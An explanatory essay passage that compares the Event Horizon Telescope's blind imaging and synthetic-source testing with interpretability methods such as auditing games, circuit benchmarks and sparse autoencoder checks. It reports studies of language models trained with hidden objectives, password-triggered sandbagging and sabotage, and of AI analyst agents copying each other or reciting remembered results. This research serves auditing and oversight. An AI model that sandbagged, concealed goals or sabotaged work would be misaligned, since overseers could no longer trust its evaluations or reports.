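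The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration divided the work among four teams and barred them from discussing with one another their images or anything about the data that might influence the imaging. A team that distrusted one station's measurements, for example, could not warn the others. Otherwise each team could process the data and make its image as it liked. Teams 1 and 2 used RML, and Teams 3 and 4 mainly used CLEAN.

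All four teams worked on an early version of the 11 April recordings, whose calibration was unfinished. After seven weeks they uploaded their images to a website that compared submissions automatically. Before anyone compared the images by eye, the collaboration used numerical measures, such as the correlation between two images, to check how consistent they were.

Every team's image showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The rings differed substantially in thickness, brightness and how the light varied around them. The table gives the total brightness of the compact source in each image and the image's misfit to the data, where a value near 1 is good.

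| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | RML | RML | CLEAN | CLEAN |
| Compact brightness (janskys) | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Early data: closure phases | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Early data: closure amplitudes | 1.20 | 2.16 | 2.15 | 1.43 |
| Later data: closure phases | 1.13 | 5.40 | 2.28 | 1.89 |
| Later data: closure amplitudes | 2.12 | 5.41 | 3.90 | 5.32 |
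| Later data with 10% extra error: closure phases | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| Later data with 10% extra error: closure amplitudes | 0.46 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

None of the images fitted the early data to within the random noise. The later release averaged the measurements over each scan, which lowers the noise and exposes smaller errors. With these data, every team's misfit to the closure amplitudes rose. When the collaboration allowed for an extra 10 per cent error in the measurements, all the misfit values fell to between 0.46 and 1.36. At that tolerance the data cannot rule out any of the four images, although the images differ visibly.

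Without the allowance, Team 1's image has the lowest misfit in every row, but its total brightness differed from that of the other three teams' images. A majority vote would have chosen about 0.42 janskys. All four teams' values lie outside the collaboration's later estimate of 0.56 to 0.82 janskys. The misfits could not have shown which brightness was right, because closure quantities do not depend on total brightness.

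The disagreement about brightness lines up with a choice about data rather than method, since Teams 1 and 2 both used RML. Teams 2, 3 and 4 left out data from the pairs of neighbouring telescopes at a single site, which also pick up light from the jet, while Team 1 apparently kept it. That may be why Team 1's figure was so much higher. The other three teams had no contact with one another, yet they made the same choice and arrived at nearly the same low number.

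### What separation prevents

Doboszewski and Elder describe the purpose of this stage as largely social. It was meant to keep the teams from copying one another, and from settling early on the first plausible picture and adjusting their settings to match it. Nobody repeated the M87 imaging with the teams in contact, so we don't know how the ban on contact affected the result.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents each test six hypotheses about the market on the same ten years of trading data for one investment fund. Each agent wrote and ran its own analysis code. In trial runs without barriers, agents found and copied one another's outputs, so the researchers isolated each agent for the main experiment. The agents then revised their reports twice, first after written criticism from AI reviewers and then after reading the five top-rated reports. The criticism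 hardly changed the spread of their estimates. Reading the top-rated reports reduced it sharply, largely because the agents imitated what they had read. Someone who saw only the final round would have mistaken this for independent agreement. People may imitate less readily than these agents did, but a junior astronomer who has seen a senior colleague's image of a ring is in a similar position.

The EHT's ban could not remove causes of agreement that existed before the teams separated. The teams all used the same recordings. Doboszewski and Elder also point out that members of different teams may have made similar choices without any contact if they had similar education and careers. Three teams dropped the same telescope pairs, perhaps for this reason, though the choice could also have been a sensible response to the data.

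The teams also knew that theory predicted a ring. Doboszewski and Elder consider whether the collaboration should have given one team only synthetic data as a further safeguard. They suggest this might have wasted the team's time, because trained astronomers could already see signs of the ring in the calibrated amplitudes. But if so, the teams had a second reason to expect a ring before they made any image. The amplitudes alone do not establish that there is a ring, since the collaboration later constructed a disk and a pair of blobs with similar amplitudes. Synthetic data without a ring would have tested whether a team that expected a ring and worked by hand would produce one anyway.

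### How far expert teams can diverge

The agreement on a ring would mean little if separate teams nearly always agreed, but in the social sciences they often do not. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues recruited 73 teams to test, with the same survey data, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the participants, 83 per cent had taught courses on data analysis. About 25 per cent of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, 17 per cent were positive and significant, and 58 per cent were not significant. The researchers recorded every step of each team's work, but the teams' choices explained very little of the variation in the estimates.

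Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, found much less disagreement in the same results. On a standardised scale, 90 per cent of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. By this measure most teams had found almost no effect, and they differed mainly over whether it was distinguishable from zero. Both descriptions of the results are accurate, just as the EHT teams agreed on the ring's diameter but disagreed on its thickness.

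*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports milder disagreement among 38 teams that analysed recordings of brain activity made with near-infrared light. At least 80 per cent of the teams agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses. Since teams that work separately do not always agree, the ring's appearance in all four images is some evidence that it is real, though the evidence would be stronger if nobody had expected a ring.

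### Auditing games

The nearest practice in interpretability is the auditing game, in which a red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and auditors try to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed this format for checking audits of language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a secret goal into a model and had human research teams look for it. The auditors are blind, as the EHT's teams were, but in an auditing game the red team knows the answer and can check the auditors' work.

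Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their red team prepared five language models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. An auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to sort them, using conversations, prompting and probes trained to detect deception. The auditors flagged all three benign models and missed one sandbagger, so they classified one model of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had two right, compared with an average of two and a half from tossing a coin for each model.

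The auditors had relied too heavily on reading transcripts and on prompting, and the benign models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes did better and correctly identified one sandbagger, but the odd habits triggered false alarms with the probes too. Retraining helped most, because training on one correct test answer was enough to bring out abilities a sandbagger had concealed, although it sometimes raised a benign model's score as well.

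An easier game, in which the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, had a better outcome. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the AI company Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. One researcher and an AI auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Averaging the work of several analysts could lose a correct minority finding in the same way.

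Both games had a single auditor or auditing team, so they tested whether an analyst could find the right answer, but not whether separate analysts would agree. The EHT had several teams and no known answer to check their images against. An interpretability version of the EHT's first stage would have several groups examine the same ordinary model, with nothing planted in it, and compare their explanations afterwards.

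### Whether copies of one model are separate analysts

Recruiting several groups of experts is expensive, and an auditor who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) presents AI agents as a solution to both problems, since researchers can start many copies from the same state. In the game from Marks and colleagues, the agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

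Pooling works here because the copies make different random mistakes. It does not help with a mistake that they all tend to make. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in each analyst's error comes from causes that all the analysts share. The average of $n$ analysts is then only as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

fully independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, then 150 copies are worth about two independent analysts, and no number of copies is worth more than two. Four teams with a $\rho$ of 0.1 are worth about three. These values of $\rho$ are invented for illustration, but several experiments suggest that the shared part is large for copies of one model.

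In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and had copies of one agent audit each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified a planted animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the researchers gave it summaries from an automated testing tool called Petri, it found the deference in 41 runs and the animal welfare behaviour in 37. Petri lowered the overall success rate slightly, from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent, but it often exposed a behaviour that most copies had missed without it.

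The most successful tools in *AuditBench* used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model being audited. The best reached 58 per cent, while SAEs gave little benefit. Interpretability tools had been much more useful in Anthropic's game, so a method's results in one game are a poor guide to its results in another.

Analysts of ordinary data sets show a similar pattern. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents disagreed with one another, but they tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had on similar hypotheses. Most of the spread in their estimates came from a few decisions. On one question, whether an agent measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 per cent of the variance. The agents ran on two Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, and each model had its own stable preferences among methods. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares 29 human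 reports with AI analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The answer was yes in 76 per cent of the human analyses and 86 per cent of the AI ones. On a 0-to-100 scale of support for a "yes", the human conclusions were spread fairly evenly, while the AI conclusions clustered around 70 and 40.

Separating AI agents also doesn't stop them from relying on what they learned in training. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used the same football data, and in pilot runs some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data. An agent asked to find a well-known circuit in a well-known model could do the same, and fifty isolated copies could all report the circuit from memory.

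Several copies of one model are more like one analyst repeating the work than like several analysts. The repeats show how much of a result is due to chance. Models from different developers should differ more in how they analyze data, but they were probably trained on many of the same papers.

### Setting up a blind comparison

Suppose three groups want to find where a language model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Before they start, they need to agree on the question and how to compare their answers. They might compare which layers each group names, or how much the verb changes when someone alters the activations each group identified. If they wait for the results, they can choose whichever measure makes them look unanimous, as the two readings of the immigration study show. Taylor and colleagues set their standard beforehand. To win, the auditors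 had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent confident that any benign model was, and a referee judged whether their evidence was clear enough.

The groups should be free to choose their own methods, as the EHT teams were, but should check that they are not all planning to use SAEs. They should not share results with one another, or remarks such as "layer 12 looks promising" or "those sentences give strange results", which are the equivalent of comments about a bad telescope. It would also help to give each group a decoy, such as a similar model trained on text in which verbs never change with the subject, without revealing which model is which. The benign models served as decoys in the sandbagging game and showed how readily the auditors raised false alarms.

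If the analysts are AI agents, they need separate file storage, a question whose answer has not been published, and neutral instructions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that a hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set.

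A practice round on a different behaviour can reveal leaks. Taylor and colleagues held a trial game partly for this purpose, and the EHT's teams tested their procedure by imaging other sources. In the real round, nobody should see another group's answer until every group has submitted a final one and someone has calculated the agreed measures. Outside critics can comment earlier if they do not pass on results, because criticism alone barely brought Gao and Xiao's agents closer to agreement.

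Once the groups have seen each other's answers, they should try again, but they need to report that work separately. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs and several other techniques after their game had ended. Some looked promising, but the researchers did not treat this as strong evidence that the auditors could have used them to win, because by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

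## Testing methods on cases where the answer is known

Separate groups can still make the same mistake, and if they have only real data, none of them will find out. For its second round of imaging, the EHT collaboration invented sources whose appearance it knew exactly, simulated what the telescopes would have recorded from them, and ran its methods on the simulated data. It then chose which of the scripts' many combinations of settings to use for M87 based on how well they performed on the invented sources.

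### Four shapes with similar data

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration tested its imaging methods on a ring, a crescent, a disk and a pair of blobs. The ring and the crescent were both 44 microarcseconds across, and the crescent was brightest in the south. The disk was 70 microarcseconds across and had no hole. The blobs were about 32 microarcseconds apart.

With these sizes, the four shapes are hard to tell apart from amplitudes alone. All four roughly reproduce the pattern in the M87 data, where the amplitude falls steeply as the separation between telescopes grows, almost vanishes at 3.4 billion wavelengths, recovers to about 15 per cent of the compact brightness, and almost vanishes again at 8.3 billion. Closure phases distinguish the shapes better, and none of them matches M87 in every respect. The ring and the disk, for example, look the same after half a turn, so every closure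 phase is either 0 or 180 degrees.

The collaboration then gave the simulated data the faults of the real data. It added a jet as bright as the shape and kept only the visibilities that the array had measured on each of the four nights. It also added noise, a random phase for every scan, and amplitude errors at every station, the largest at the telescope in Mexico. A second simulator, which models the weather and the pointing of the dishes, gave comparable results.

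### Two tests for every combination of settings

The eht-imaging script varied seven settings: the assumed total brightness (five values), the width of its starting blob (three), the allowance for systematic error (four) and the weights of its four regularisers (five values each). This gave 5 × 3 × 4 × 5⁴, or 37,500, combinations. The collaboration deliberately included values it expected to work badly. Each of the three scripts ran all of its own combinations on the M87 data and on the invented sources.

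A combination had to pass two tests, the first of which used the real data. The M87 image's misfit to the closure phases and its misfit to the closure amplitudes both had to be below 2 on every night. This test removed combinations in which the regularisers outweighed the measurements.

The second test compared the images of the invented sources with the truth. For a reconstructed image $X$ and a true image $Y$, each with $N$ pixels, the collaboration calculated the normalised cross-correlation

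$$\rho(X,Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{(X_i - \bar{X})(Y_i - \bar{Y})}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

where $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ are the average pixel values and $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ their standard deviations. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If the truth is a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 4, 4, then a reconstruction of 0, 1, 3, 4 scores 0.95, while 0, 4, 0, 4 scores 0. Doubling the brightness of every pixel leaves the score unchanged, so the score cannot reveal a wrong total brightness.

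The same score can be good for one shape and poor for another, because blurring lowers the scores of some shapes faster than others. The collaboration therefore blurred each true image by increasing amounts and recorded how its score fell. It could then convert any reconstruction's score into an equivalent blur, the amount of blurring that would give the true image the same score. To pass, a combination needed an average equivalent blur over the four shapes smaller than the array's resolution, taken here as the finest stripe spacing it measured, about 25 microarcseconds.

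The collaboration used the name "Top Set" for the combinations that passed both tests. It made its main images of M87 with the combination from each script's Top Set that had the smallest average blur. The lower rows of the table give that combination's equivalent blur in microarcseconds.

| | DIFMAP | eht-imaging | SMILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations tried | 1,008 | 37,500 | 10,800 |
| Combinations in the Top Set | 30 | 1,572 | 529 |
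| Share that passed | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Blur: ring | 19.4 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Blur: crescent | 19.0 | 9.3 | 10.6 |
| Blur: disk | 18.5 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Blur: two blobs | 19.8 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

DIFMAP's values are all close to 20 because CLEAN's last step blurs the picture by that amount. DIFMAP's results on the first test are more concerning. Its images usually failed, so the collaboration allowed for an extra 10 per cent error in every visibility before testing them. It made no such allowance for the other two scripts. On 5 April, even DIFMAP's best combination had a misfit to the closure phases of 6.03 before the allowance, which reduced it to 0.85.

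DIFMAP had to meet the loosest standard of fit, for two reasons. It worked from ten-second averages, while the test used averages over whole scans. It also gave less weight to ALMA, the very sensitive array in Chile, whose measurements are so precise that tiny discrepancies count heavily. But the 10 per cent allowance for systematic error was generous, since the collaboration had put that error at under 4 per cent for closure amplitudes. The looser standard matters because DIFMAP's assumptions differ most from the other scripts', so its agreement with them is worth the most.

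The survey also showed which assumptions the images needed. No eht-imaging combination passed with the entropy term switched off, so the picture made with no regularisers did not qualify. Most of the combinations that passed gave entropy a weight of 100, and none gave it 1,000. DIFMAP never passed with a window 40 or 50 microarcseconds wide, presumably because the disk would not fit inside. The survey did not determine the total brightness. Every value tested appears in a Top Set, and the best combinations for DIFMAP and SMILI assumed 0.5 janskys, although the invented sources had 0.6.

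The size of a Top Set doesn't measure confidence. The collaboration points out that its surveys were coarse and the resulting images do not form a probability distribution. If it had tried twice as many values near a good setting, more combinations would have passed, but they would have added no evidence about M87.

### Whether the scripts turn a disk into a ring

Settings chosen by their results on four shapes might suit those shapes so well that they make anything else look like one of them. The collaboration checked for this by leaving out one shape at a time when choosing settings. In the most informative case, it chose settings using only the ring, the crescent and the two blobs, and then imaged the disk. All three scripts produced a filled disk that looked like none of the other shapes.

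This is good evidence that the scripts do not create holes. Two of the three remaining shapes had dark centres, so the selection could easily have favoured settings that create one. The disk's amplitudes also nearly vanish at the same separations as a ring's, so the data would have allowed a script with any tendency towards rings to produce one.

The four shapes leave some possibilities untested. All of them fit within about 70 microarcseconds, and none has details finer than 10. Bright, compact sources farther out would have shown up as a poor fit in the first test. To test fine detail, the collaboration ran the final settings on a snapshot from a simulation of gas around a black hole. On this source, the scripts were more likely to miss a ring than to produce a false one. The two RML scripts measured a ring 38 microarcseconds across, compared with 36.5 in the snapshot. DIFMAP, with its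 usual blur, showed no prominent ring, and its measured diameter was 26 microarcseconds with an uncertainty of 20.

### Errors the scripts had in common

Because the collaboration had the true images, it could also see where the scripts agreed with one another but were all wrong. For example, they all missed the jet, which supplied half of the total light. Missing it did not distort the compact shapes.

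Every script also made the rings too wide. The invented rings were much thinner than the array's resolution, and no method can reliably recover structure that fine. DIFMAP's extra blur widened its rings further. When the collaboration halved that blur, DIFMAP's widths matched those of the RML scripts, which were still too large. The collaboration therefore treats any measured width as an upper limit.

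The crescent's orientation is a more awkward case, because nothing in the images would have revealed the error. The true angle was 150 degrees, measured from north towards east. The RML scripts gave a median of 141 degrees, with an uncertainty of 5. DIFMAP was further off, and its angle changed from night to night. If the crescent had been a real object, the two RML programs would have agreed on an angle that was wrong by nearly twice the stated uncertainty. The collaboration concluded that its procedure may underestimate the uncertainty in this angle.

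The methods recovered the diameter most accurately. For the 44-microarcsecond crescent, the RML scripts gave 42 and DIFMAP gave 40, or 43 with half the blur. These errors are small but all in the same direction, because blurring a ring moves its brightest line inwards. Analysts can include an error in the final uncertainty if they understand it and have measured it on invented sources, which is impossible if they have run the methods only on real data.

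### Seven methods and a blind test

EHT astronomers later ran a harder test, reported in *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017–2021 EHT observations* (Akiyama, Albentosa-Ruíz and colleagues, 2025). They simulated data for the 2017, 2018 and 2021 arrays, using a different snapshot of a gas simulation for each year. They then reconstructed images with seven methods: two based on CLEAN, three based on RML and two Bayesian. The Bayesian methods estimate a range of plausible images together with the station errors. The people who reconstructed the images did not know what the true images were or how the data had been generated.

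In every year, each method's image had a correlation above 0.975 with the true image. All seven methods recovered the ring's diameter to within 2 microarcseconds and its orientation to within 5 to 10 degrees. Their estimates of total brightness varied more, again because of the gap in the array's coverage.

Polarisation, the direction in which the radio waves vibrate, was harder to recover. It carries information about magnetic fields near the black hole. Six of the seven methods, all except Themis, tended to underestimate the average polarised fraction across the ring. This fraction is sensitive to resolution because blurring mixes light with different directions of vibration, which partly cancels. The range across all seven methods still included the true value, but a majority vote would usually have been too low. The bias was generally smaller with the 2021 array.

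The test also exposed a programming error in one RML method, MOEA/D. After Akiyama and colleagues revealed the true images, they traced a problem in the method's results to its regulariser for polarisation. They fixed the error, reran the method and stopped counting its results as blind. With only M87 data, astronomers could have mistaken the effects of the error for an ordinary disagreement between methods.

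This time the collaboration relied on the variety of its seven methods instead of building a Top Set, and it made only a reduced search of the settings for eht-imaging. For the 2017 data, the resulting uncertainty was consistent with that from the original survey.

Neither approach can make up for missing measurements, such as those needed to detect the jet. In 2021, two new stations in France and Arizona added telescope pairs that measure broader stripes, and their data gave the EHT its first constraints on light outside the ring. Researchers now also use simulated data to plan such additions. *Constraining the jet base emission of M87\** (2026) applies RML and Bayesian imaging to simulated observations of the jet's base with past and future arrays.

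### Networks with a known mechanism

Test cases are harder for interpretability researchers to make than for astronomers, who can simply draw a disk. Interpretability researchers need a network whose inner workings they already know, but the usual way to make a network is to train it, which leaves its workings unknown.

A test of neuroscience's methods shows why the effort is worthwhile. Researchers applied the field's standard tools, such as disabling one part at a time, to a 1970s microprocessor whose design is fully documented. The results looked plausible but did not explain how the chip works.

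One solution is to write the mechanism by hand. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so the researcher knows what each part does. But compiled weights are organized far more neatly than trained ones, so a method could succeed on compiled networks and fail on trained ones.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, a collection of 86 transformers whose weights come from training but whose circuits are known, because researchers chose the circuits and trained the networks to contain them. The training rewards each network for correct outputs and for how it responds when researchers swap its activations. Swapping an activation inside the intended circuit should change the output as altering the matching step of the known algorithm would, while swapping one outside the circuit should leave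 the output the same.

On these networks, the researchers compared several automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask that switches parts of the network on or off. A third method estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. ACDC's lead over this method was not statistically significant, which is a good result for the gradient method because it needs far fewer runs of the network.

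*InterpBench* argues that a technique that cannot recover circuits in these networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Success is harder to interpret because each network has one intended circuit, and its training suppresses the alternative pathways that often interfere with such techniques in ordinary models.

### Benchmarks on ordinary language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a two-part benchmark with four tasks and five models. The first part compares how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains that each method produces circuits of various sizes and is scored on their faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The second part tests how well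 methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as a digit to be carried in a sum. The organisers change the variable at the place the method identified and check whether the output changes as expected.

These scores, unlike those in *InterpBench*, measure how well an explanation predicts what a model does. They correspond to the EHT's first test, the misfit to the real data. The EHT's second test, closeness to the truth, needs networks with known circuits. A good result on the first kind of test is not enough, because in the XOR experiments dozens of different circuits perfectly reproduced the behaviour of one tiny network.

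In the first part, Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based methods and methods that train a mask did best. This is somewhat at odds with the poor performance of subnetwork probing, which also trains a mask, on networks with known circuits. Improved versions of the method might explain the difference. Training a mask may also be good at finding some faithful circuit but poor at finding the intended one.

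In the second part, the best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions in activation space from examples of how the output should change. SAE latents did no better than the network's own neurons, which they are supposed to improve on. Comparing SAEs with distributed alignment search favours the latter, because it is given the variable in advance and SAEs are trained without it. The comparison with neurons doesn't have this problem, because neurons aren't fitted to the variable either.

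Entries to the later competition improved on these results. Entrants found circuits more successfully by combining several methods and filtering out components whose importance was unstable. They got much better at locating variables by allowing nonlinear relationships between activations and variables, where earlier methods had allowed only linear ones. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a sufficiently flexible mapping can score well on such tests even if the network does not carry out the proposed algorithm, so this second improvement needs to be checked against known answers.

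The auditing games described earlier also have known answers, but less detailed ones. A researcher who trains a model to defer to users can check whether an auditor finds that behaviour. The researcher doesn't know which parts of the network produce it, however, and so can't use the game to check the auditor's account of the mechanism.

### Invented features for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can test SAEs on synthetic activations instead of activations from a network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides software for doing this on a large scale. The software generates a list of features, assigns each a direction, selects which are active in each example, and adds up the active ones. Some features tend to occur together, and some depend on others, as "poodle" depends on "dog". There are more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. The researcher then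 trains an SAE on the sums and compares its latents with the list of features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version with 16,384 features, each with a random direction, and SAEs with only 4,096 latents. Such an SAE can match a quarter of the features at most, much as an SAE for a real model may be too small for everything the model represents. To score a latent, the researchers pair it with the feature whose activity it tracks best. Suppose the feature is active in 100 examples, and the latent is active in 80, of which 60 are right. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.6. The score, called F1, is

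$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

A score like this is impossible for a language model, because no list of its true features exists. Researchers instead use indirect measures, such as how well a few latents can predict a property of the text. The paper's plan is to calculate both the indirect measures and the true score on the same invented data, to see whether the indirect measures track the true score. The EHT could compare images with the truth directly, so it did not need this step, but it did something similar when it converted correlation scores into equivalent blurs.

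Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit SAEs used the overlap between features in synthetic data to improve their reconstructions without learning the true features. These SAEs select the dictionary entry that best matches the activation, subtract it, and repeat with what remains, which is very close to what CLEAN does with points of light. A researcher who had only a language model's activations would have seen the lower error and mistaken it for an improvement.

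An EHT-style survey would catch this. Researchers could train SAEs with many combinations of dictionary size, sparsity and encoder design, then keep those that both reconstruct a real model's activations well and recover invented features. The matching pursuit design would pass the first test and probably fail the second. The survey would show how much the latents vary among designs that pass both tests, though it would not identify one correct SAE.

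### Networks with nothing to find

A disk tests whether a script will produce a hole that isn't there. The equivalent in interpretability is running a method on a network that has not learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an experiment of this kind in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the brain whose activity predicted the emotion.

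The mistake was to make many comparisons without correcting for their number. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a thousand comparisons will produce about fifty. To show that the same thing happens in AI, the paper analysed a language model called BERT with random weights as it processed 300 film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and words such as "awful" help to predict whether a review is positive.

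Researchers have tested interpretability methods in this way since at least 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the maps could still look convincing after the researchers had randomised the network's weights. Randomising the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map that still looks convincing probably reflects the image more than the decision.

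The most thorough test of this sort for SAEs is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025). They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on five versions of each.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | Replaced all weights with random ones of similar size |
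| Partly randomised | The same, but kept the trained lists of numbers that represent each word at the input and output |
| Untrained | Used the model's weights from before training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every word a new random list of numbers each time it appeared |

A language model described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, using texts that activated each one. The language model was then given each description with text samples in which certain words were marked, and had to identify the samples whose marked words had actually activated the latent. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. In the largest model, SAEs from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained version, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer lead. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were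 also often similar between the random and trained versions.

The test shows that a high score is poor evidence of learned concepts, because the score measures how well a description fits a latent, not whether the latent comes from training. Even a random network turns the word *river* into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for it, and the description "the word *river*" will predict that latent well. Heap and colleagues note that the SAE may be faithfully describing the little that a random network does. The test does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

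A second measurement, the entropy of each latent's activity over different words, did separate the versions. A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Entropy alone would not be enough to separate the versions, because the control, whose activations were noise, also had high entropy. Only the trained models had latents that were both easy to describe and active on many different words.

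Heap and colleagues cite earlier research with a different result, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is a special case, because its words already correspond to concepts and each word is rare. A useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare, and no single symbol stands for it.

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise the tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines. If a dictionary of random directions scored the same as a trained one, the score could not justify the effort of training.

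### Measuring a finding against random networks

A random network is more useful as a yardstick than as a pass-or-fail test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies. If no randomised copy scores as well as the trained network, the probability of such a result by chance is at most

$$p = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies this is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Suppose a probe for positive reviews is right 85 per cent of the time on the trained network and between 68 and 74 per cent of the time on 20 random ones. The finding passes, but without the comparison the researcher might have reported an accuracy 35 points above guessing, when only about 14 of those points are due to training. In the paper's own tests on probes, the comparison removed some findings and made many of the others much smaller.

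For a probe this is cheap. An SAE is another matter, because the researcher has to train a new one for each randomised copy.

Randomising the whole network tests only whether training matters at all. The paper also lists narrower controls. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned. Testing a partly trained copy shows when the structure appeared. Shuffling the labels, so that reviews are marked positive or negative at random, tests whether the probe can fit anything it is given. For a claim that a particular layer stores the subject of a sentence, randomising the block that contains that layer would be more useful than randomising the whole network.

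### How closely a test case has to resemble the real thing

The EHT chose invented sources that would produce measurements like M87's, since the measurements were all it could compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly justify their invented activations by pointing out that SAEs trained on them show the same weaknesses as SAEs trained on language models. For example, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning good latents, and changing the number of active latents trades precision against recall.

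That is some reassurance, but each invented feature is a single straight direction, as an SAE assumes, and real features may not be. A model that arranges the weekdays in a circle breaks this assumption, and the benchmark doesn't test such cases. Doing well on it therefore shows only that an SAE works when its main assumption is true, though doing badly is still informative because the conditions were favourable. Adding curved features would be a simple improvement.

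Networks with known circuits are hard to make for realistic tests, because researchers cannot be sure which algorithm a network learns through ordinary training, and forcing it to learn a particular one may change how it represents things. The EHT avoided this problem because the physics that turns a picture into visibilities is the same for an invented disk and a real black hole. Nobody has an equally firm theory of how training turns data into mechanisms.

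Random networks avoid the question of realism by using a real architecture, but they are a weak test. They can't write a sentence or add two numbers, so they are easy to tell apart from the trained model. The disk was a stronger test because its amplitudes looked like M87's. Interpretability mostly lacks an equivalent, which would be a network that behaves just like the one under study but works differently inside.

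A researcher could run a small test of this kind by using the training method from *InterpBench* to build two networks that compute XOR by different algorithms but give identical outputs. The researcher would then give both to a colleague without saying which is which. If the colleague's method finds the same algorithm in both networks, it is wrong about at least one of them.

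## Which features of the M87 image survived

The tests on invented sources gave the EHT collaboration one best combination of settings for each of its three scripts. It ran each script with those settings on the real data from each of the four nights, which gave twelve images of M87. All twelve contain a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that is brighter in the south and darker in the middle, but the rings differ in other ways. DIFMAP's rings are thick and smooth, while the two RML programs produced thinner rings with bright knots along the lower half, and the centres of SMILI's rings are almost completely black. The collaboration had to decide which of these properties to attribute to M87.

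### Five measurements of a ring

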